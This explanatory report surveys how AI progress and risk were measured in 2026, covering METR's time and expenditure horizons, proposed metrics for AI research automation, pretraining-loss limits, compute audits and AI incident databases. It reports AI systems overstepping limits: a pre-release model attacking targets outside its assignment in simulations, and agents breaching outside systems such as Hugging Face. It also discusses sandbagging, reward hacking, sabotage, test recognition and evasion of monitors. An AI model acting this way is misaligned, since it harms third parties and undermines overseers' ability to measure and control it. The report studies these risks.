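| Unreleased models are missing | Too low | Too low when the gap widens |
| Tasks are tidier than real work | Too high for everyday use | Unknown |

Nobody knows the size of most of these effects well enough to subtract them, but their directions are still useful. The scores probably overstate how close AI is to doing most office work. If the question is whether a dangerous ability already exists somewhere, the bigger concern is that weak harnesses, sandbagging and unreleased models make the measured level too low.

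### Readings at the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to saturation with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes more open-ended work and new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially.

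The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, so they can track progress that the coding tasks no longer show. But scoring them is slower and more subjective, and METR's staff may prefer designs that resemble their own. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the scale is less certain for these newer tasks than for the older, mid-length ones.

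METR has also tried a measure without a fixed maximum. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper up to that budget, after which the person is. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

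METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. A measure in dollars can keep rising after a pass-or-fail test has reached its limit. But this measure covers a single contest, and its figure for human cost is based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model.

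Epoch AI's index still separates strong models from weak ones, but according to Zvi in *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are tied at the top. A high rank doesn't mean that a model can replace a worker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This was a small test by one employer, but the employer can judge the quality of the work directly, which automatic scoring can't do.

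ARC-AGI-3 can still rank models on the standard harness, where Astra scored 63% in September. On the other harness, top scores are nearly at the maximum, so the benchmark can barely distinguish the best models.

Developers let the UK AI Security Institute test models before release, so it can study behaviour that public scores miss. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber-misuse filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model, without being asked, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others would install. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. The test measures a model's tendency to carry out such attacks as well as its ability, and a rate of 29% leaves room to record large increases. However, if newer models recognise the simulation, a lower rate in future tests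 could reflect either safer behaviour or better detection of tests.

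## Measurements from inside AI companies

In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Zvi, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Only the scores of unreleased models ruled out the possibility that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

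Outside estimates of compute have a similar gap, because they don't show how a developer divides its compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report. The hypothetical 60-day run on a quarter of Abilene's chips would take about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, so a guess based on data-centre capacity could easily have been much too high.

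*AI research automation*, the use of AI systems to develop AI systems, is even harder to observe from outside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. For example, a model that writes excellent code may save little time if researchers spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish. Only the companies have the records needed to measure the speedup.

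### Fourteen possible metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could collect. The metrics are meant to show how far automation has gone, whether it speeds up safety research as much as other research, and whether people can still understand and control the process. The table gives the paper's ratings of how feasible each metric is and how sensitive the results would be for the company.

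| Type | What the company would measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Models' scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Experiments | AI alone against people alone and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its checks catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Misaligned behaviour in tests, such as reward hacking | High | Low to moderate |
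| Experiments | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff reports of AI use and time saved | High | Low |
| Surveys | The part AI plays in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI-made work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
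| Operations | Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisation | Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

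Only test scores and staff surveys contain little sensitive information, and companies already publish some of both. Both are weak evidence of actual automation, because scores describe what a model could do and surveys depend on how well people judge their own work. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the questions' level of detail and the framing. Earlier METR research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

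For some of the more sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, with perhaps only industry totals made public. They also recommend reading several metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

Most of the 14 are lagging indicators, and research speed need not rise in proportion to automation. Suppose AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then takes 19% of the original time, so research runs 5.3 times as fast. If AI also does the remaining 10% ten times as fast, research runs ten times as fast. The last ten percentage points of automation add more speed than the first ninety, which a chart of the automated share would not show.

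### Researcher time, compute and capital share

Chan and colleagues propose using software to classify what researchers do on their screens, to measure how they spend their time. Ordinary research includes writing code, designing experiments, reading papers and attending meetings. Work with AI includes instructing coding assistants, reviewing their output and fixing their mistakes. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. A shift from ordinary research to work with AI would be strong evidence of automation, and the time spent on review would show how much people still check the AI's work.

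Using software to record how employees spend their working hours is moderately feasible. Someone has to write the software, and employees may object to having their screens watched. Hours don't measure the quality of the work, and the software would miss mental effort and any thinking done away from the computer. A change in company priorities could also shift hours between categories without any change in automation. Broad categories would reveal little to competitors, but a detailed breakdown could expose a company's strategy.

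The measure could also start to fall as automation increases. A researcher who spends ten hours a week reviewing AI-written code might decide to check only a tenth of it. Her hours with AI would fall from ten to one, although AI would write as much code as before. To distinguish her from a colleague who has stopped using the tool, a monitor would also need to know how much AI-written code each of them uses.

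The compute metric divides a company's total compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. Internal inference includes the coding and research agents that employees use, so a shift towards it could indicate automation. Comparing it with customer use helps separate automation from ordinary growth. If internal inference triples from 5 to 15 units while customer use triples from 20 to 60, the company may simply have grown. If customer use rises only to 30, internal inference has risen from a quarter of customer use to half, which could indicate automation.

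Measuring how a company divides its compute among activities has moderate to high feasibility because companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan large training runs. The main task is sorting workloads by activity, which software could do by tagging each one. But the categories may differ between companies, and a more efficient method can shrink an activity's share even if the company does just as much of it. Customer demand also affects the split. The figures are highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources and how productively it uses them. Many developers stopped disclosing even pretraining compute in 2024.

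Capital share is the simplest of the three:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for research and development}}{\text{total research and development spending}} \times 100$$

If AI replaces human labour, compute should make up a growing share of a company's spending, called its capital share. Feasibility is high because accountants already record the numbers, and sensitivity is moderate because the ratio doesn't reveal any particular technique. But the capital share can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If the price of compute rises by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 82%. Larger training runs or wasted compute would also raise it.

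The capital share also responds less to automation as it approaches 100%. If a company that spends $9 billion on compute and $1 billion on labour replaced half of its labour with existing machines, its capital share would rise only from 90% to about 95%. Compute spending per dollar spent on labour would double from 9 to 18, so that ratio is the better series to plot.

### What Anthropic publishes about itself

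Anthropic published some internal figures in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" corresponds to AL4, a level on Anthropic's own scale, and people still supervise the work. About 30,000 agents ran at once. In the week of 13–20 July, 6% of the compute used for AI research went to safety.

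The 26% doesn't translate directly into speed. If it is a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would run 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from better results or from help with the other 74%. Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, so the share that Claude leads probably leaves out much of the acceleration.

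Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model may overrate work by a similar model, and even an unbiased rater can inflate a small share. If Claude led 10% of the work, and the rater recognised 90% of that but wrongly counted 15% of everything else, the published share would be 22.5%. Switching to a new rating model could also change the published share even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by having each new rating model grade a fixed set of old projects.

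A one-week figure can also mislead because the safety share depends on what other research is running that week. Suppose safety research uses 6 of a company's 100 units of research compute and a training run uses 50. If the run ends and its chips move to serving customers, the safety share rises from 6% to 12% with no increase in safety research. A company that chooses the week can pick a flattering one. Publishing the figure every week would solve both problems, as would letting an outsider choose the week afterwards.

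Anthropic also decides what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so whether that work counts as safety depends on how broad the definition is. Until companies use the same definition, one may report a low share and another a high share for the same research. The agent count is even harder to interpret, because 30,000 agents could be running separate experiments, or they could be waiting, repeating failed attempts and checking one another's work. It would be more informative to know how much compute the agents use and how much of their work staff accept.

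### Pretraining loss

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. Its *loss* measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and there are $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A lower loss means better predictions. Loss is the logarithm of *perplexity*, so people also call it log-perplexity. Developers can measure it long before a model's release, which makes it an early indicator for anyone with access.

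In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss curve in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't claim to know which ones.

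He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He argues that loss should stay informative after today's benchmarks have saturated. He also lists drawbacks, which Mint's *Explained* summarises. Developers use different test data, and loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also ignores gains from later training and from letting a model reason before it answers. The lowest possible loss is unknown, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

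Equal drops in the curve can represent very different amounts of progress, depending on that unknown minimum. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30.

The test set is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Most outsiders therefore can't check the result, as with private benchmark tasks. An exception is Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with OpenAI's permission and reported 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

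The comparison works because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one method splits 1,000 bytes of code into 300 tokens and the model's loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. If another method splits the same code into 270 tokens and the model predicts the whole text equally well, the loss per token becomes 1.00. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, and Microsoft suggests this for comparisons between companies. OpenAI changed its method with GPT-4o, and Zvi is concerned that the published curve may not correct for that.

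OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly in 2026. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the recent fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The curve therefore doesn't measure automation, even if every point is accurate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small.

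Kaplan replied on 4 December with loss curves for successive Claude models. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but argued that loss alone isn't enough to contain the risks, because *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. His figures for OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports them, show the same problem more clearly.

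| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have virtually the same loss, but their Epoch AI scores are 22 points apart. Epoch AI's best score has been rising by roughly 14 points a year, so the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

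Kaplan also expects developers to find ways around a limit on loss. If they relied more on reinforcement learning instead, badly designed rewards could teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Restricting the size of pretrained models might not make them safer either. In Anthropic's automated tests, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, though he cautions that larger models may recognise the tests more often. He agrees with OpenAI that better pretrained models can do more reasoning internally, without writing it where a monitor could read it, which is a good reason to keep tracking loss even if it makes a poor limit.

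As an alternative, Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of AI research automation, and outside auditors based in the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. These measures cover more of the risk than loss does, but most are harder to reduce to a number that outsiders can compare every month.

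### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a developer's records was METR's review of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and spending on AI agents over time. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The agreed scope of the interviews was wide but excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant data in a few cases, according to METR's account as quoted by Zvi.

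METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that, as of October 2026, models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

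The unreleased models behind this result were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and the last finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

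A twelvefold productivity gain is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress unless other things limit the pace. If both numbers were right and AI caused all of the acceleration, progress would have risen only with about the fourth root of productivity. Employees may also have thought of the tasks where AI helps most, or counted work they would not have done without it. METR finds the self-reports consistent with a doubling but difficult to interpret, and they deserve less weight than the benchmark scores.

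uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, includes METR's reasons why its estimate could be wrong. It may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal rate for that period would have been 20% higher, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates have risen further recently, and because AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

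METR found no sign of a bottleneck in compute, data or new methods that would prevent further progress within 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so this finding supports its forecast less than it appears to.

The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report of about 100 pages, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk.

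Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

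Much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagree about some of them. According to uncutnews.ch, METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A second group with the same data could test whether METR's conclusion depends on who did the analysis.

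McCandlish's argument is convincing for training methods, but less so for summary numbers. Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, suspected that the full report contained pretraining losses and argued that OpenAI's disclosure showed they couldn't be that commercially sensitive. Kaplan published Anthropic's curves within a month of METR's report. Outsiders don't know whether those curves were among the redacted data, but Anthropic was able to publish at least one similar series.

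### Has AI doubled the pace?

In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's factor of two, reported in November, covers acceleration from all causes, not only AI. If AI accounts for 60% of METR's estimated increase of 0.9 times the old rate, it has raised the pace to 1.54 times that rate. Zvi reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, so both findings could be right. At the top of METR's interval, the same 60% would give slightly more than a doubling.

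The baseline periods also differ. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, sets its threshold at two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year, whereas METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was slower in the earlier years, today's pace is a larger multiple of the policy's baseline than of METR's. METR could also include models that finished training after Anthropic's finding. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the report and the policy. McCandlish promised further analysis from Anthropic, including where the company stands against the policy. To resolve the disagreement, that analysis would have to include the baseline and the method for separating AI's contribution from other factors.

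### Audited compute accounts

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes replacing one-week snapshots with regular compute accounts. They designed the accounts to verify that a company has slowed its work on more capable models, but the accounts would also provide an indicator for continuous monitoring.

Each company would log every use of its chips in chip-hours, along with the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data. If an AI agent started a job, the log would link the job to that agent, so an auditor could measure how much work agents launch on their own. If a customer's contract forbids the company from keeping their data, the log would record how much the customer used but not the text.

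Software and staff would then convert the chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the work into categories. "Capabilities" would include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. This rule makes it much harder to label mixed projects as safety research, although Dean and Larsen acknowledge that many borderline cases remain. Spare chips, downtime and racks not yet in use would count as idle.

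In an illustrative breakdown, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to research that doesn't increase capabilities. Another 4% goes to running classifiers that check for misuse, 7% is idle, and 2% serves customers while producing data that the company later trains on. The non-capabilities research is 4% of all compute but 6% of research compute, so any published share should come with its denominator.

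The company might publish an account every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The account would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category were misclassified, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If 2% were misclassified, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the project's description that it was misclassified.

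An outside auditor would verify each account. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak if companies have strong reasons to misreport, but think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. Nobody has yet shown this at a working AI company. An error of that size would matter little for a capabilities share of 64%. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, however, the error would be larger than the 4% share for non-capabilities research, which many safety researchers would most want to follow.

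Accounts of this kind show where compute goes but not what it achieves. To assess that, Anthropic has committed to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. McCandlish says METR's assessment was separate from this commitment but illustrates why such evaluators are a good idea. METR's *Updates* describes similar but shorter work, in which three-week tests of the internal systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

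An evaluator with long-term access could update the same measurements every month and notice when a company changes a definition. But the evaluator might avoid publishing unwelcome findings for fear of losing that access. The contract should therefore specify in advance which numbers the evaluator may publish and how often. If the company can redact results after seeing them, outsiders can't tell whether it withheld a number to protect a trade secret or to hide bad news.

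## Incident databases and the delay before incidents become public

Company records can show how capable models are becoming, but most of the harm happens outside those companies. The public usually learns of it through news reports, court documents or an admission by the company involved. Three public collections organise this material. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on submissions and human editors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a second collection, which gathers cases automatically from the news. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts the AIID's records by type and severity of harm and collects none of its own.

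### How the three collections work

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which encourages people to send in doubtful ones. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part and which harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. To decide whether a case qualifies, editors check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, real or nearly real harm, and adequate evidence. They assess causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't rule on whether the allegations are true.

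How the AI Incident Database (AIID) defines "near harm" matters a good deal for monitoring. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own fault and stops usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked. Editors also normally exclude laboratory demonstrations, and they exclude service outages unless someone documents a serious consequence. These rules are sensible for an archive of harm, but they mean the AIID will often have no record of a model that attempted something dangerous and was stopped by a safeguard, which a safety researcher may care a great deal about.

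The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. A commercial service groups news articles into events, and a small language model discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model classifies the rest, first from a summary and then article by article, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. This process identifies around 10 incidents or hazards a day from about 1,000 AI-related events.

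To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing records most similar to each new one, and a language model checks whether any match. The system adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so coverage of a lawsuit or investigation months later can cause one incident to be recorded twice.

AIID editors attach later articles, lawsuits and official findings to the original record. They deliberately allow one overlap, where a disinformation campaign and a notable event within it can each have a record.

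The MIT tracker takes its definition and inclusion rule from the AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains the original method. A language model summarised and classified each incident, then rated the severity of the harm in a second request. In spot checks, the severity rating for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. The tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so a new model release could have changed the ratings of old incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents and acknowledges that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation.

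| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | Same as the AIID |
| Who selects | Human editors | Language models | AIID editors |
| Duplicates | Editors add new reports to the old record | Software merges similar events, but late articles may start a new one | Same as the AIID |
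| Languages | Skewed towards English | Many | Same as the AIID |
| Updates | When editors finish a record | Daily, for events one to four days old | Depends on new AIID records |
| Download and reuse | Free snapshots, without article texts | OECD terms apply, and publishers keep the rights to articles | Charts are free to view |

The AI Incident Database's *Terms of Use* put the incident records, classifications and list of merged duplicates under a Creative Commons licence. Users may share and adapt them if they credit the source and keep the same licence. Anyone can therefore save dated copies and see how the counts change. The licence doesn't cover the text of news reports or submissions waiting for an editor.

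The AIID's future is less secure than its popularity suggests. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reports that users downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 full copies of the database in one month, and that hosting costs then rose sharply. The organisation is seeking sponsors among companies that sell risk and compliance services, and offers them early access to data and direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship may keep the database running, but sponsors would see new incidents before the public does, and they have a commercial interest in how serious AI risk looks.

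### What the counts can show

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AIID had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor reached a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. That average is about eleven times the AIID's monthly average for 2025, largely because software can search far more news than a few editors can.

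The OECD gives its daily average as about 10 in one place and about 30 in another. Its published series peaks at 435 in a 31-day month, or about 14 a day, so the lower figure fits better. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been applying the new method to older records. Until it finishes, differences between figures from before and after the change may partly reflect the method.

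Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that the AIID's counts for past years also keep changing. Editors add old incidents when evidence turns up, so older years have had more time to accumulate reports. A fair comparison would use counts taken equally long after each year ended, such as the 2024 count in April 2025 and the 2025 count in April 2026.

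Even a perfectly comparable rise has several possible causes:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{use of AI} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

The number of recorded incidents alone can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or safer, because use and the share of harms recorded can also change. If recorded incidents rise by 55% while use rises by 40%, harms per use rise by about 11%, provided the share recorded stays the same. If journalists' growing interest instead raises that share by a quarter, harms per use fall by about 11%.

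Telling these explanations apart requires a denominator, a measure of how much use could have led to harm. Aviation has a good one in passenger miles, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths since 1970 after adjusting for them. AI needs several: miles for driverless cars, conversations for chatbots, and applications screened for hiring software. Companies hold most of these numbers. The Census Bureau's share of firms using AI could serve as a rough denominator for accidents at work, but it doesn't cover people who make deepfakes at home. That is a large gap, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

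Dividing incidents by usage doesn't remove the effect of press attention. One check is to divide incidents by all AI-related news events, which gives about 1% on the OECD's figures. If both numbers double, greater coverage could explain the whole rise in incidents. But a burst of stories about AI investment would lower the percentage even if AI caused no less harm. A better check is to track a type of harm that almost always becomes public, such as deaths in driverless-car crashes. If deaths per mile stay flat while reports of minor collisions per mile rise, increased reporting is a more likely explanation than an increase in collisions.

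The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage instead of totals. Shares are less sensitive to a general rise in AI news, but a theme's share can fall even as its coverage grows. If total coverage doubles and a theme's share drops from 20% to 15%, the theme still has 50% more coverage than before.

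### Estimating how many incidents both lists missed

The overlap between two lists contains some information about the cases on neither. Ecologists use this to count fish: they mark a catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called *capture-recapture*. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the lengths of two lists of incidents, $m$ the number on both and $N$ the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the first should contain the same share of the second list as of all incidents, so $m/n_2 = n_1/N$, and therefore

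$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one list has 360 incidents, another has 900, and 180 are on both. The estimated total is 360 × 900 / 180 = 1,800. The two lists together contain 1,080 different incidents, so an estimated 720 are missing from both. The usual formula for random error gives a 95% margin of about 170 either way.

That margin assumes the lists are independent, and lists built from news aren't. Suppose there were 3,600 incidents and the press covered half of them. If the first list includes 20% of the covered incidents and the second includes 50%, independently of each other, the lists have 360 and 900 entries, with 180 in common. The estimate is again 1,800, which is the correct number of incidents in the news but half the true total. Matching the lists more carefully would not reveal the other 1,800.

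There is a second problem within the news. Prominent stories are more likely to reach both lists, which makes the overlap too large. Suppose that 600 of the 1,800 covered incidents are prominent:

| | Number | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent incidents | 600 | 270 | 540 | 243 |
| Obscure incidents | 1,200 | 90 | 360 | 27 |
| Total | 1,800 | 360 | 900 | 270 |

Within each row the lists are independent, because the first includes 45% of the prominent incidents and 7.5% of the obscure ones, whether or not they are on the second. But the totals give an estimate of 360 × 900 / 270 = 1,200, which is a third too low even as a count of incidents in the news. Analysts can fix this by estimating prominent and obscure incidents separately, if they can tell which is which.

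Other errors raise the estimate. If analysts fail to recognise 30 of the original 180 matches, it rises from 1,800 to 2,160. It also rises when the OECD's software splits one incident into two, because the second list gets longer without any new overlap. Analysts would also have to remove hazards and near harms, since only incidents with actual harm meet both definitions. A capture-recapture estimate based on the AIID and the OECD monitor is best treated as a rough estimate of publicised incidents, and probably an underestimate of all incidents.

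The MIT tracker can't serve as another list because every incident on it comes from the AIID. That makes $m = n_2$, so the formula returns $N = n_1$, as if the AIID had missed nothing. This dependence is easy to overlook. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) names the AIID and the MIT tracker side by side as sources for its classification of AI failures. A useful third list would come from outside the press, for example from insurance claims or the reports that some laws require companies to file.

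### How long the 2026 cases took to come out

An incident reaches a database after two delays. Someone first has to make it public, and then editors or software have to add it. The OECD has cut the second delay to a few days, but it can't shorten the first, which in 2026 ranged from days to months in cases where AI agents reached or probed outside systems without authorisation.

The dates below for the attack on the software platform Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. The dates for Anthropic's cases come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and those for OpenAI's September disclosures come from the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. "By" marks the latest possible date.

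| Who or what the agents reached | Event | Developer's discovery | Public disclosure | Disclosed by | Delay to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3–5 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | Tests dating back to April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Up to about four months |
| US government sites (OpenAI's agents) | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | Probably weeks or months |
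| An outside chatbot (OpenAI's agent) | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | At most 5 days |

The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the company announced it. OpenAI found out four days later that its agents had probably been responsible. An attack can therefore be public for some time before anyone can classify it as an AI incident. Detailed reports from OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood followed on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The OECD's four-day window had closed by then, so its software could easily have treated the reports as a new event.

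Developers disclosed the other cases themselves. A public count on 29 July would have included none of Anthropic's three, although the tests went back to April. Such a table would benefit from a separate column for the date on which a company notifies those affected, because until then they may not know that they need to check their systems, even if the developer has already fixed the problem on its side.

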